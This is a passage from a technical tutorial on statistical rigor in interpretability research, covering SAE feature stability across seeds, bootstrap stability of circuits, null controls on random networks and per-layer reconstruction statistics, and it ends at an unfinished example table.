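Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, all on the same activations in the same order. For each feature *i* in one SAE, they estimated a reappearance probability:

*p*ᵢ = (number of other SAEs containing a feature with cosine ≥ 0.7 to *i*) / 95

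A feature counted as stable if it was found in at least 95% of the other 95 SAEs (91 or more), and as unstable if it was found in at most 5% (four or fewer). About 52% of features were stable and 10% were unstable.

Unstable features were active at 0.18% of token positions on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. The unstable features also tended to respond to spelling. Among features with reasonably accurate labels, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones. For example, one unstable feature responded to words beginning with "Tor", while a stable one responded to expressions of purpose such as "so as to". GPT-5 sorted 100 features into the two groups with 88% accuracy from their labels alone.

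To measure what each group contributes, the researchers masked randomly chosen features by setting them to zero. They masked four unstable features for every stable one because unstable features are less active. Masking the stable features still reduced the explained variance substantially, while masking the unstable ones barely changed it. The researchers then put the masked reconstructions back into GPT-2 and measured how well it predicted the next token. Masking stable features again worsened the predictions much more.

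The geometry of unstable features suggests that they are not noise. The unstable features of one SAE occupy fewer dimensions than the stable ones. Their effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions a set of directions effectively uses, was 59–65% of the maximum, compared with 80–81% for stable features. A subspace fitted to the unstable features of one SAE gave a good approximation of the unstable features in the others, so the dimensions are largely the same from run to run.

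Individual features can fail to match even when they span the same subspace. Suppose one SAE learns three perpendicular directions, and another learns a rotated set in the same three dimensions. One of the rotated directions might be at an equal angle to each of the original three. Its cosine with each of them is then 1/√3, or about 0.58, so it has no match at a threshold of 0.7, even though both sets can express exactly the same activations.

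Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the 80 almost every time, but features corresponding to the other 20 reappeared only about 25% of the time. The mechanism can therefore produce unstable features, though the researchers acknowledge that this doesn't show it accounts for every unstable feature in GPT-2.

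More training reduced the unstable share at first, but the share then levelled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens. Estimation error should keep shrinking as data accumulates, so the plateau suggests non-identifiability, or runs getting stuck in different local optima, which is how Paulo and Belrose explain seed dependence.

Before discarding a feature that fails to reappear, an analyst should check whether the features of other runs can jointly reconstruct its direction. If they can, a claim about the subspace may hold even though the claim about the single feature doesn't. Analysts can also pool features from several runs and keep those most likely to reappear. Gerasimov and colleagues built SAEs this way, and after brief further training these had nearly the same explained variance as ordinary ones.

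### Circuits under resampling

A typical circuit search scores every edge on every input, averages the scores over a dataset, and keeps the highest-scoring edges. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) examined how much variation enters at each step.

They first computed exact scores by patching one edge at a time in GPT-2 small. Even these scores varied widely between inputs, often with a standard deviation of about half the mean. Exact scores are slow to compute, so most researchers use a gradient-based approximation called edge attribution patching. With the approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

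Averaging removes much of this variation. Averaging over 100 independent inputs reduces a standard deviation of half the mean to 5% of the mean. But in its last step, the search keeps some edges and drops others. Edges with nearly equal averages can easily change order, so a small change in the scores can produce a visibly different circuit.

Méloux and colleagues measured the effect with the bootstrap, which biologists also use to assess evolutionary trees. They drew a new dataset of the same size from the original, with replacement, so some examples appeared more than once and about 37% did not appear at all. They then repeated the whole search. They did this 100 times for each of eight combinations of model and task, using GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The tasks were making a verb agree with its subject, completing a range of years with a later year, and working out who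 received an object in a short story.

They also repeated the analysis with new datasets from the same source and with paraphrased prompts. They did not paraphrase the prompts for the verb task, so the second column below gives averages for the five combinations that have results under all three conditions.

| What varied | Mean Jaccard index, all combinations | Mean Jaccard index, same five combinations |
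|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resamples | 0.561 | 0.43 |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 0.75 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.80 |

The low bootstrap figure is surprising, because a new dataset of the same size should change the average scores about as much as a resample does. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual edges vary with the sample while the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts. But the conditions may have differed in some other way, because resampling alone is unlikely to produce a gap as large as the one for Llama-3.2-1B on the short-story task. There, the circuits disagreed with the full model on 66% of inputs under the bootstrap and on 15% with new datasets.

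The paper tentatively suggests calling a circuit stable only if its mean Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples. Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.8 share 89% of their edges. Of the eight combinations, only GPT-2 small on the verb task passed, with every resample giving the same circuit. The next best combination scored 0.69.

The threshold is harder for small circuits to meet. Under one setting in the study, the short-story circuit in the instruction-tuned Llama had just seven edges. Swapping one of them gives 6/8 = 0.75, which is below the threshold, whereas one swap in a circuit of 200 edges gives 199/201 = 0.99. An analyst with a small circuit would do better to report how often each edge appears, the counterpart of a feature's reappearance probability. When Méloux and colleagues varied several settings at once and collected 330 circuits from GPT-2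 small, 464 of the 32,491 possible edges appeared at least once, but only a few appeared in more than 80% of the circuits.

A circuit can have a high score without being faithful. On the verb task, circuits for Llama-3.2-1B had a mean Jaccard index of 0.80 across new datasets, but they gave a different answer from the full model on 77% of inputs.

The circuit found can also depend on how the input is corrupted. In one experiment, Méloux and colleagues corrupted the input by adding random noise to the token vectors, with amplitudes from 0.01 to 5. The edges selected in GPT-2 small changed with the amplitude, and the overlap between circuits was most erratic at around 0.2. These changes are not simply estimation error, because the estimand also changes with the amplitude. Which edges carry the effect of a slight disturbance is a different question from which carry the effect of a large one.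 Analysts should report results for every amplitude they tested, or explain why one amplitude is right for their claim. The choice of scoring method can matter even more, since different approximations sometimes return circuits with almost no edges in common.

### How stability can be manufactured

An analyst can also raise a stability score without making the result more dependable. One example is the archetypal SAE, which Thomas Fel and colleagues introduced in 2025. Each of its decoder directions must be a weighted average of representative data points, which a clustering algorithm finds beforehand, though a relaxed version allows small departures from this rule. Fel and colleagues reported that different runs agreed more closely than runs of ordinary SAEs, and attributed this to the constraint.

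Brzozowski and Chung noticed that every archetypal run began with the same decoder, because each used the same cluster centres as its starting directions. The distance between two runs was therefore zero before training. When they gave ordinary SAEs the same shared start, the advantage of the constraint disappeared. The distances below are 1 minus the average cosine after one-to-one matching, so a lower distance means the runs are more alike.

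| SAE | Distance, image model | Explained variance, image model | Distance, language model | Explained variance, language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| Ordinary, shared start | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

They also ran the opposite test, starting archetypal SAEs from different random decoders. After 50 million tokens, two such runs were about 0.35 apart on average, measured from each feature to its nearest neighbour in the other run. Ordinary SAEs had come within about 0.17, so the constraint slowed convergence in this setting. The experiments cover one class of images and one layer of Pythia-160M, without a search over settings. The constraint could still help elsewhere, but the original comparison can't be evidence that it does.

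Brzozowski and Chung recommend plotting the distance between runs throughout training. If runs start far apart and come together, the data must be pulling them towards similar answers. If they start together, their agreement at the end is very weak evidence of this. Paulo and Belrose describe a similar case. Google DeepMind used one seed for all the SAEs in its Gemma Scope collection, so an earlier study's success in matching features between neighbouring layers probably depended partly on that choice.

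The way analysts measure similarity can inflate stability as well. Cosine similarity measures angles from the origin, and activations in a language model often have a large mean, which makes them all seem to point in roughly the same direction. In Pythia-160M, Brzozowski and Chung found that subtracting the mean activation reduced the average cosine similarity between different cluster centres from 0.362 to 0.002. Analysts should subtract the mean before comparing directions that, like cluster centres, are computed from the activations.

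Constraints can produce more convincing gains. In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) fixed the inner product of each feature's encoder and decoder directions at 1. Runs with this constraint but different seeds stayed closer together throughout training than ordinary runs did, and reconstruction also improved.

Circuit searches can gain stability by leaving out uncertain components. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) run an existing search 1,000 times, each time deleting each example with a fixed probability. They include a component in the final circuit only if the runs show, with high confidence, that the search selects it more than a fraction *τ* of the time. They rule a component out if the search excludes it that consistently, and abstain on the rest, which also stay out of the circuit.

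This comes with a mathematical guarantee. With 99.9% confidence, no decision to include or exclude a component would change if someone added, removed or replaced up to *r* examples, where *p* is the probability of deletion:

*r* = log(1.5 − *τ*) / log *p*, rounded down

With *τ* = 0.95 and *p* = 0.6, the guarantee covers one edit. With *p* = 0.99, it covers 59.

The resulting circuits are often smaller, and some are more accurate. For an image classifier tested on ImageNet, accuracy rose from 83% to 95% while the share of components in the circuit fell from 70% to 34%. On the task of completing a range of years, GPT-2 circuits reached the same accuracy with 75–80% fewer edges. A simple majority vote over the same 1,000 runs did worse on images, so averaging alone does not explain the improvement there, and abstaining also contributes.

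Anani and colleagues test each image circuit only on pictures of its own class, so a circuit can reach high accuracy by losing the components that would have favoured other classes. On deliberately difficult photographs, the full model was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits 94%. Those circuits may have isolated the evidence for their class, but they do not reproduce the full model's behaviour.

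Some of the GPT-2 experiments deleted each example with probability 0.99 from a set of 100 prompts, which leaves one prompt per run on average and none in about 37% of draws. In those experiments, the guarantee is only that 59 edits would not change the outcome of a vote among searches that each had almost no data. Anani and colleagues repeated the whole procedure on images with 40 different seeds and found that the circuits overlapped by 0.973 on average, but they describe certification as "stable by construction". Anyone reporting such a score should also report the share of components on which the procedure abstained. That share rose to between 50% and 75% when the procedure used only 50 images per class and required stability under many edits.

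Certification would not have caught the false circuit in the two-node network. Almost every random subset of a reasonably large dataset contains both inputs, so the fixed-order search would return the same wrong answer nearly every time, and the procedure would certify it.

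## Running the analysis on a network with nothing to find

An analysis can give the same answer every time because it would give that answer for almost any network. To test for this, the analyst can run a null control, which is the same analysis on a system known to lack what they are looking for. If a probe scores nearly as well on a network with random weights, its score is poor evidence that the real network learned anything relevant. Economists use a similar check, the placebo test, on causal estimates.

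### The dead salmon

In the best-known example, from neuroscience, Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in a functional MRI scanner, which measures brain activity indirectly through blood oxygen (*Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, 2009). They showed the salmon photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling (Stanford Law School, *What a dead salmon reminds us about fMRI analysis*, 2009). The analysis tested each voxel (a small cube of the scanned volume) separately and found clusters of active voxels in the salmon's brain cavity and spinal column.

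The cause was multiple testing. A typical scan contains about 130,000 voxels, so a threshold of *p* < 0.001 would flag about 130 of them by chance. When the researchers corrected for the number of tests, no active voxels remained.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a similar test on BERT, an early language model, with all its weights randomised. The experiment ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the network and correlated the main directions of variation in each layer's activations with whether the review was positive. Some of the correlations were significant at the 5% level before any correction. A probe trained on the same activations also predicted sentiment better than chance, although the network had learned nothing.

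A correction for multiple testing would probably remove the correlations, which were individually weak. The probe's success can be harder to dismiss, because a random network's activations still depend on the words in each sentence, whereas the salmon's brain was not responding to the photographs. A probe can learn that the activations produced by "awful" tend to go with bad reviews. That relationship is real, so no correction will remove it, and the analyst has to find out how well the same probe does on random networks.

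### From a score to a p-value

The test has four steps:

1. Choose a test statistic *T*, such as a probe's accuracy on held-out data or a circuit's faithfulness, and compute it for the real network.
2. Make *B* null networks by destroying the thing in question and keeping as much else as possible, for instance by redrawing all the weights at random.
3. Rerun the whole analysis on each null network, including any tuning and any selection of the best layer or feature.
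4. Count how many null scores are at least as high as the real one, and compute the p-value:

*p* = (1 + number of null scores ≥ *T*) / (*B* + 1)

The added 1s count the real network as one of the networks being ranked. If it were another null network, it would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so *p* would be 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time. This holds for any number of null networks *B*, but the smallest possible p-value is 1/(*B* + 1), which is 0.048 with 20 null networks and 0.0099 with 100.

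Suppose a probe classifies the sentiment of 1,000 test sentences, half of them positive, and gets 71% right. Guessing would get 50%, with a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, so the probe is 13 standard errors above chance. The analyst then trains the same probe on each of 20 random networks. These probes average 68%, and two of them reach 71% or more, so the p-value is (1 + 2)/(20 + 1) = 0.14. The original probe beats chance by 21 points, but the probes on random networks beat it by 18 on average, and the 3-point difference could easily be luck.

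An analyst who tests several layers still needs to correct for multiple testing. With 12 layers, the simplest correction lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.05/12, or 1/240, and reaching that takes at least 239 null networks. Twenty are enough if the analyst instead uses the best layer's score as the test statistic and compares it with the score of each null network's own best layer.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applied the test to BERT, using 100 random networks for comparison. For sentiment, probes on every layer of the trained model beat guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks, though the later layers showed a growing advantage. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random networks. The other layers may still contain plenty of information about parts of speech, because much of it is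 already in the token vectors and survives a pass through random layers. Comparing a probe with random networks instead of chance excludes that information and measures only what training added.

### Choosing what to destroy

Each null control removes something different, so the choice determines which question the test answers.

| What to destroy | What remains | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
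| All the weights | The architecture and the input text | Does the result depend on training at all? |
| All the weights except the token vectors | What the model learned about single tokens | Do the layers add anything to the token vectors? |
| The weights of one block | The rest of the trained network | Does the result depend on what this block learned? |
| The orientation of the activations, using a random rotation | All distances and angles between activations | Does the result depend on individual neurons? |
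| The labels, by shuffling them | The activations | Are the activations related to the labels at all? |
| The later part of training, using an earlier checkpoint | What the model learned first | Had the result already appeared by then? |
| The directions or activation patterns an SAE learned | The trained network | Does the SAE's score depend on what the SAE learned? |

The place-name experiment on Pythia-160m randomised the layers but kept the token vectors. The share of variation the probe explained fell from 45% to about 38% after passing through the random layers. The trained model's final layers scored higher than that by about 25 standard deviations of the null scores. If the experiment had randomised the token vectors too, the layers would have appeared to add geographic information that was already in the token vectors.

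Some controls are too easy to beat. Shuffling the labels reduces a probe to chance, so the sentiment probe in the example above would have passed this control. Other controls can't test the method at all. Randomly rotating the activations is a good control for claims about single neurons, but it doesn't change the score of a linear probe with a standard penalty, because the probe can rotate its weights to match.

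### Saliency maps that ignore the model

Null controls became prominent in interpretability through work on image classifiers. A saliency map is a feature attribution that highlights the pixels that most influenced a classification. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues noticed that some of these maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. A person who sees the outline of a bird in a map may take it as the reason the classifier labeled the image "bird".

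"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" proposed two tests. The first randomises a trained network's weights layer by layer, starting from the output, and compares the saliency map at each stage with the original. The second trains a network on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them, then compares its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. High similarity counts against a method in both tests, because a map that stays the same when the model changes can't be explaining the model.

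Plain gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients during backpropagation, failed. Its maps hardly changed even when every layer was random. Integrated gradients was a less obvious case, because its maps still showed the bird after several blocks were random, but the pattern of positive and negative scores lost all correlation with the original almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The method multiplies gradients by the input, so the image stays visible even when the gradients are noise.

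Yona and Greenfeld (2021) objected in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that these results depend on the task. One of the datasets, MNIST, consists of single handwritten digits on a blank background. A good map for a trained network should highlight the digit, but a map for a random network may highlight it too, because there is nothing else in the image. The two maps would then match even if the method worked perfectly.

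They therefore designed tasks in which the correct maps should differ. In one, they added a rectangle or circle to some of the digits, then trained one network to recognise the digit and another to recognise the added shape. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object for each network, and these maps looked different from the random network's. Their evidence is mainly example maps judged by eye, which Adebayo and colleagues had warned against, but here the researchers knew what the maps should show. The objection applies to all null controls. A method can give the same answer for the real network and the random one because that answer is correct for both, so the analyst should look for a case where the answers ought to differ.

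### SAEs trained on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran null controls on SAEs. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and made three random versions of each. For the first, they redrew every weight matrix from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the trained one. The second was the same but kept the trained token vectors, and the third used the model's weights from before training. They also ran the trained model on noise, giving each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

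A language model wrote labels for 100 features from each SAE, then used each label to judge which marked tokens had activated the feature. For the largest Pythia model, the scores from trained and random networks overlapped, while those from the noise control were close to chance. The trained and random networks were also closer to each other in explained variance than either was to the noise control.

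The label scores distinguished trained from random networks better in the smallest models. Heap and colleagues also mention two earlier studies with clearer differences, one on single-layer transformers and one on models trained on chess games. An analyst therefore can't tell whether a metric will pass this control without running the control on a similar model.

The features themselves differed between trained and random networks. Heap and colleagues measured the entropy of each feature's activation across tokens, which is zero for a feature that responds to only one token and higher for one that responds to many. Entropy rose in later layers of trained networks but tended to stay low in random ones, so most features in random networks responded to one token or a few. A label such as "the word *lawyer*" can be accurate for a feature like that, and earn a high score, even if the network has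 computed nothing of interest. High entropy doesn't prove that a feature is abstract either, since the noise control also had high entropy.

How the researchers randomised the weights also mattered. Networks with redrawn weights of the original size resembled the trained network more closely than the untrained network did, so the untrained network alone would have been an easier control to beat.

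### Why random networks keep structure from their inputs

Suppose, as SAEs assume, that an activation vector is *h* = *Dz* + noise, where *D* holds the directions and *z* the mostly zero strengths. Multiplying by a matrix of random weights *W* gives:

*Wh* = (*WD*)*z* + *W* × noise

The directions have changed from *D* to *WD*, but the strengths *z* are the same. If a strength was positive only for the word "lawyer", it still is, and an SAE can find it by learning the new direction. Even a network with random token vectors gives "lawyer" the same vector every time. The noise control removed this consistency, which probably explains why its label scores fell to chance.

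Real networks also contain nonlinear steps. Heap and colleagues found in small experiments that these may make the data look even sparser. When they passed pretrained word vectors through a random two-layer network, SAEs could reconstruct the outputs more sparsely than the original vectors at the same explained variance. They leave open whether preserving structure or adding it matters more in random transformers.

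The features an SAE finds in a random network may accurately describe the simple things the network does with its input, which is a partial defence of SAEs. But a good label score is not evidence that the model learned the feature. Heap and colleagues say they are not claiming that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones.

Stability across seeds can distinguish a trained network from a random one when label scores don't. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a random GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared across seeds. Across a wide range of matching thresholds, the share of stable features fell sharply and most features were unstable, although some labels still scored highly. An analyst who reports that half of an SAE's features are stable should therefore also report the share for a random network.

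### SAEs with frozen random parts

Another kind of null control keeps the trained network and randomises part of the SAE. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted designs:

- **Frozen decoder:** the feature directions stay at their random starting values, while the encoder learns when to activate each one.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.
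- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder directions stay random, so a random projection largely decides which texts activate each feature. The SAE learns only activation thresholds and the decoder.

The soft-frozen design came from an observation about ordinary training. After 5% of training, one SAE already had an explained variance of 0.80, compared with a final value of 0.86, yet most of its decoder directions had barely moved.

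The researchers trained SAEs on layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, using 500 million tokens for each. Besides explained variance, they used three common measures of SAE quality. For interpretability, one language model labelled each feature and another used the label to predict which texts would activate it. For sparse probing, they tested whether a probe could detect a concept, such as positive sentiment, from the single most relevant feature. For causal editing, they replaced, for example, some feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" so that the model would place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French.

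On layer 12 of Gemma, the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.87 on interpretability and 0.73 on causal editing, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for the fully trained SAE. The frozen decoder scored 0.69 on sparse probing, compared with 0.72 for the fully trained SAE. These are the best scores among the restricted designs on each measure. The table gives averages over three seeds for one type of SAE with an L0 of 160.

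| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No restricted design matched the trained SAE on every measure. Korznikov and colleagues made 30 comparisons for each measure across all models and layers. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of single-feature probing and 20 of causal editing. Each design had only three seeds, so the non-significant differences are weak evidence that the SAEs were equally good.

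The restricted designs are also less random than they may seem, because the soft-frozen decoder can still learn a good deal. A direction whose cosine with its starting point is 0.8 can have a cosine of up to √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 with a perpendicular direction favoured by training, whereas the closest of 73,728 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would typically reach only about 0.09. But this freedom doesn't explain most of the performance. Raising the minimum cosine to 0.95 reduces the 0.6 to 0.31, yet it lowered probing only from 0.659 to 0.637 and editing from 0.728 to 0.681.

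The frozen decoder is a weak control for probing and labels, because both depend on when a feature activates, and its encoder can still learn this. The frozen encoder is a better control. It scored 0.638 on probing, compared with 0.5 for guessing, so its margin over guessing was about 62% of the trained SAE's. Roughly 30% of its features had interpretability scores above 0.7. With tens of thousands of features, some will match almost any concept by chance, much as some of the salmon's voxels matched the photographs.

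The causal editing score averages how often an edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves other facts alone, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. One frozen SAE on Llama reconstructed nothing and still scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. On layer 19 of Gemma, trained SAEs scored only about 0.51. Similar scores for frozen and trained SAEs mean very little in these two settings, because even the trained SAEs barely beat an edit that does nothing. The result on layer 12, where the trained SAE scored 0.72, is much more informative.

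High scores on these measures are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the features a model uses. The similar scores are not evidence that it has failed to find them, since measures that can't separate good features from random ones would give similar scores either way. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of evaluation methods rather than a verdict on SAEs, although they also found that most SAE designs recovered few of the true features in synthetic data.

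A defender of SAEs could reply that features work in groups, so testing them one at a time misses what training achieves. Korznikov and colleagues answer that the best restricted designs were only 3–8% behind the trained SAEs when probes used five features. But their figures give the objection some support, because in five of the six combinations of SAE type, model and layer, the trained SAE led by more with five features than with one. Five is also a very small group for an SAE with more than 70,000 features.

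For new kinds of SAE, Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three restricted designs on the same data with the same settings, using several seeds where possible, and reading the gap on each measure separately. Each SAE took them about 12 hours on one GPU. They have not tried the method on transcoders, so how large the gaps would be there is unknown.

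## Reading sparsity, dead features and unexplained error layer by layer

Before starting reruns or null controls, which take a lot of computing time, an analyst can check an SAE or transcoder with one pass over held-out text. This pass shows how many features are active per token, how many never activate, and how much the reconstruction misses. Comparing these numbers across layers is a quick way to find layers where training went wrong, but it provides much weaker evidence that training succeeded.

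### The basic statistics

Suppose an SAE or transcoder has *n* features and the analyst runs it on *N* token positions. Let *z*ᵢ be the strength of feature *i*, *y* the vector to reconstruct (a layer's activations for an SAE, an MLP's output for a transcoder), *ȳ* the mean of *y*, and *ŷ* the reconstruction.

| Statistic | Formula |
|---|---|
| Density of feature *i* | *f*ᵢ = (positions where *z*ᵢ > 0) / *N* |
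| L0, the average number of active features | *f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₙ |
| Dead share | (features with *f*ᵢ = 0) / *n* |
| Explained variance | 1 − (average of ‖*y* − *ŷ*‖²) / (average of ‖*y* − *ȳ*‖²) |
| Loss recovered | (loss with *y* ablated − loss with *ŷ* in place of *y*) / (loss with *y* ablated − ordinary loss) |

The loss in the last row is the full model's error in predicting the next token.

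An L0 of 60 could mean that 60 features are always active, or that 6,000 features are each active 1% of the time. A histogram of feature densities, usually on a logarithmic scale, distinguishes the two cases.

The share of features counted as dead depends on how much text the analyst uses. A feature that activates once in a million positions on average has a 37% chance of never activating in a sample of a million positions, but almost no chance of never activating in ten million. Dead shares are therefore comparable only between samples of similar size.

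Some analysts also forget to subtract the mean activation *ȳ* when computing explained variance, which inflates the score when the mean is large. If the squared length of the mean is nine times the variance, a reconstruction that always outputs the mean scores 0.9 instead of 0.

The averaging method also matters. Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, found that their evaluation disagreed substantially with their training logs because one pooled all the data and the other averaged over batches. If two batches of equal size each have an error of 1 but variances of 10 and 2, averaging their error-to-variance ratios gives 30% unexplained, while dividing total error by total variance gives 17%.

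A few huge activations can also dominate explained variance. If one position in a hundred has a squared deviation of 10,000 and the rest have 1, a reconstruction that captures only the huge one explains 99% of the variance. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where an ordinary SAE used 593 features on the direction with the highest variance, although disrupting that direction had no effect on the model after the first token. An SAE trained to preserve the model's output used only two features on it. Analysts should therefore recompute explained variance without the first position.

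Loss recovered measures behaviour more directly, but it depends on the ablation. Suppose a model's ordinary loss is 3.0 and rises to 3.2 when the reconstruction replaces *y*. If setting *y* to zero raises the loss to 10, the reconstruction recovers 6.8/7, or 97%. If replacing *y* with its mean raises the loss only to 4, the same reconstruction recovers 0.8/1, or 80%. Published studies use both ablations.

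### Error nodes, replacement and completeness

An attribution graph shows how the features active on one prompt influence one another and the model's output. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build these graphs from transcoders. Since no transcoder is perfect, they add the remainder, *y* − *ŷ*, as an error node at each layer and token position. With these nodes included, the graph exactly reproduces the model's output on that prompt.

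Error nodes guarantee this match however bad the transcoders are, so it is not evidence for the graph. Wagle and colleagues used KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, to compare the output probabilities of Llama-2-7B-chat and its replacement model. The divergence was 0.0014 with error nodes and 46.96 without them. They present this as a validation of error nodes, but the second figure also suggests that the transcoders approximate the model poorly. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so giving every token the same probability would score at most about 10.4 on the usual version of the measure. If the figure of 46.96 is per token, the transcoders alone did far worse than that.

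Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. They start with a matrix *A*, in which *A*ₜₛ is the share of node *t*'s input that comes from node *s*. The shares use absolute values and sum to 1 for each node that has inputs. Adding up the influence along paths of every length gives:

*B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*

The row of *B* for the output contains each node's total influence on it. Error nodes have no inputs, so any path traced back from the output ends at either a token of the prompt or an error node. The replacement score is the share that ends at tokens:

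replacement = sum of *B*(output, *s*) over all prompt tokens *s*

The completeness score looks at each node's direct inputs instead. If *w*ₜ is node *t*'s influence on the output (1 for the output itself) and *e*ₜ is the share of its input that comes from error nodes, then, summing over the output and the features:

completeness = Σ *w*ₜ(1 − *e*ₜ) / Σ *w*ₜ

Suppose a token activates one feature, that feature activates a second, and the second drives the output. If each of the three links supplies 80% of its target's input and error nodes supply the rest, the completeness score is 0.8. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51, because it counts only paths that avoid error nodes entirely.

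Longer paths therefore lower the replacement score even when the features are equally good. Ameisen and colleagues compared ordinary per-layer transcoders with cross-layer ones, whose features can contribute to the MLP outputs of all later layers. Each type had 10 million features in total.

| Transcoder | Completeness | Replacement | Average path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 | 2.3 |
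| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 | 3.7 |

Applying the chain calculation gives 0.80 to the power 2.3, or 0.60, and 0.78 to the power 3.7, or 0.40. Shorter paths could thus account for most of the difference in replacement. They make the graph easier to read, but not necessarily more accurate. In one example, the cross-layer transcoder collapsed a chain of seven Copenhagen features into features at layer 1. If the model builds up the signal in steps, the shorter graph leaves those steps out.

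Pruning also changes the scores, because Ameisen and colleagues count every removed node as an error. In one graph, completeness fell from 0.87 with 236 nodes to 0.58 with 27. Analysts should report the scores before and after pruning.

These measures can't be converted into one another, so a claim that an analysis "explains 60% of the model" means little unless it specifies the measure. Shi and colleagues list three published figures for Anthropic's models: SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance in activations, 39% of path influence in graphs passed through error nodes, and graphs gave researchers satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts.

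### Reading the profile across layers

Wagle and colleagues trained a transcoder with 4,096 features for each of the 32 layers of Llama-2-7B-chat. They report that several early layers collapsed under a sparsity penalty of 10⁻⁶. Layer 0 reached an L0 of 2.7 with 99.29% of its features dead, which leaves about 29 alive. They say that removing the penalty in layers 0 and 2–5 restored the features without harming reconstruction, and that every layer then explained more than 98% of the variance.

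Their published measurements don't match this account. These are some of the layers, with the same measurements for Pythia-6.9B, another 32-layer model:

| Layer | L0, Llama | Explained variance, Llama | L0, Pythia | Explained variance, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 0.975 | 72.1 | 0.979 |
| 1 | 179.4 | 1.000 | 116.5 | 0.954 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 0.212 | 137.3 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 0.440 | 153.9 | 0.999 |
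| 10 | 16.0 | 0.688 | 136.2 | 0.983 |
| 20 | 195.7 | 0.942 | 165.4 | 0.959 |
| 30 | 835.2 | 1.000 | 250.1 | 0.990 |
| 31 | 1,376.3 | 0.998 | 771.5 | 1.000 |

Layers 3 and 5 of Llama still look collapsed. A note with the measurements lists the same penalty for every Llama layer, so the measurements may describe the transcoders before the repair. But they also show 0.0% dead features in every layer of both models, including layer 0, where 99.29% of features had been dead. Either the measurements come from different transcoders or the counting method changed, and a reader can't tell which.

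Even if removing the sparsity penalty repaired a layer, its L0 would not be comparable with that of its neighbours, because nothing in the training objective would favour sparse features. Milder remedies are to lower the penalty or to add a training term that makes dead features reconstruct whatever the live ones miss.

A healthy profile is hard to define. Wagle and colleagues describe a U-shaped pattern in which the middle layers are the hardest to reconstruct, but Pythia doesn't show it. Its explained variance was lowest at layer 2 (0.873) and at least 0.975 in each of layers 9 to 16. L0 rose with depth in both models and jumped at the last layer, so a late rise alone doesn't indicate a fault. In Llama, though, L0 reached a third of all the features, which is too many to count as sparse.

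The penalty can cause part of such a rise. In the standard loss, the reconstruction error is squared and the penalty is not. If one layer's outputs are ten times as large as another's, the error term grows a hundredfold and the penalty only tenfold, so the same λ is effectively ten times weaker. If training divides the error by the variance, larger outputs make the penalty stronger instead. Analysts can avoid this by scaling every layer's outputs to the same average size before training. They can also retrain a few layers at half and at double the penalty. If the profile's shape changes, it reflects the training settings at least as much as the model.

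A statistic that stays flat across layers may not be evidence of anything. For example, a TopK SAE has an L0 of *k* in every layer because the analyst chose *k*, so only the other statistics are informative.

The table below is invented. It describes an eight-layer model with 16,384 features per layer, trained with the same penalty throughout.

| Layer | L0 | Dead share | Explained variance | Loss recovered |
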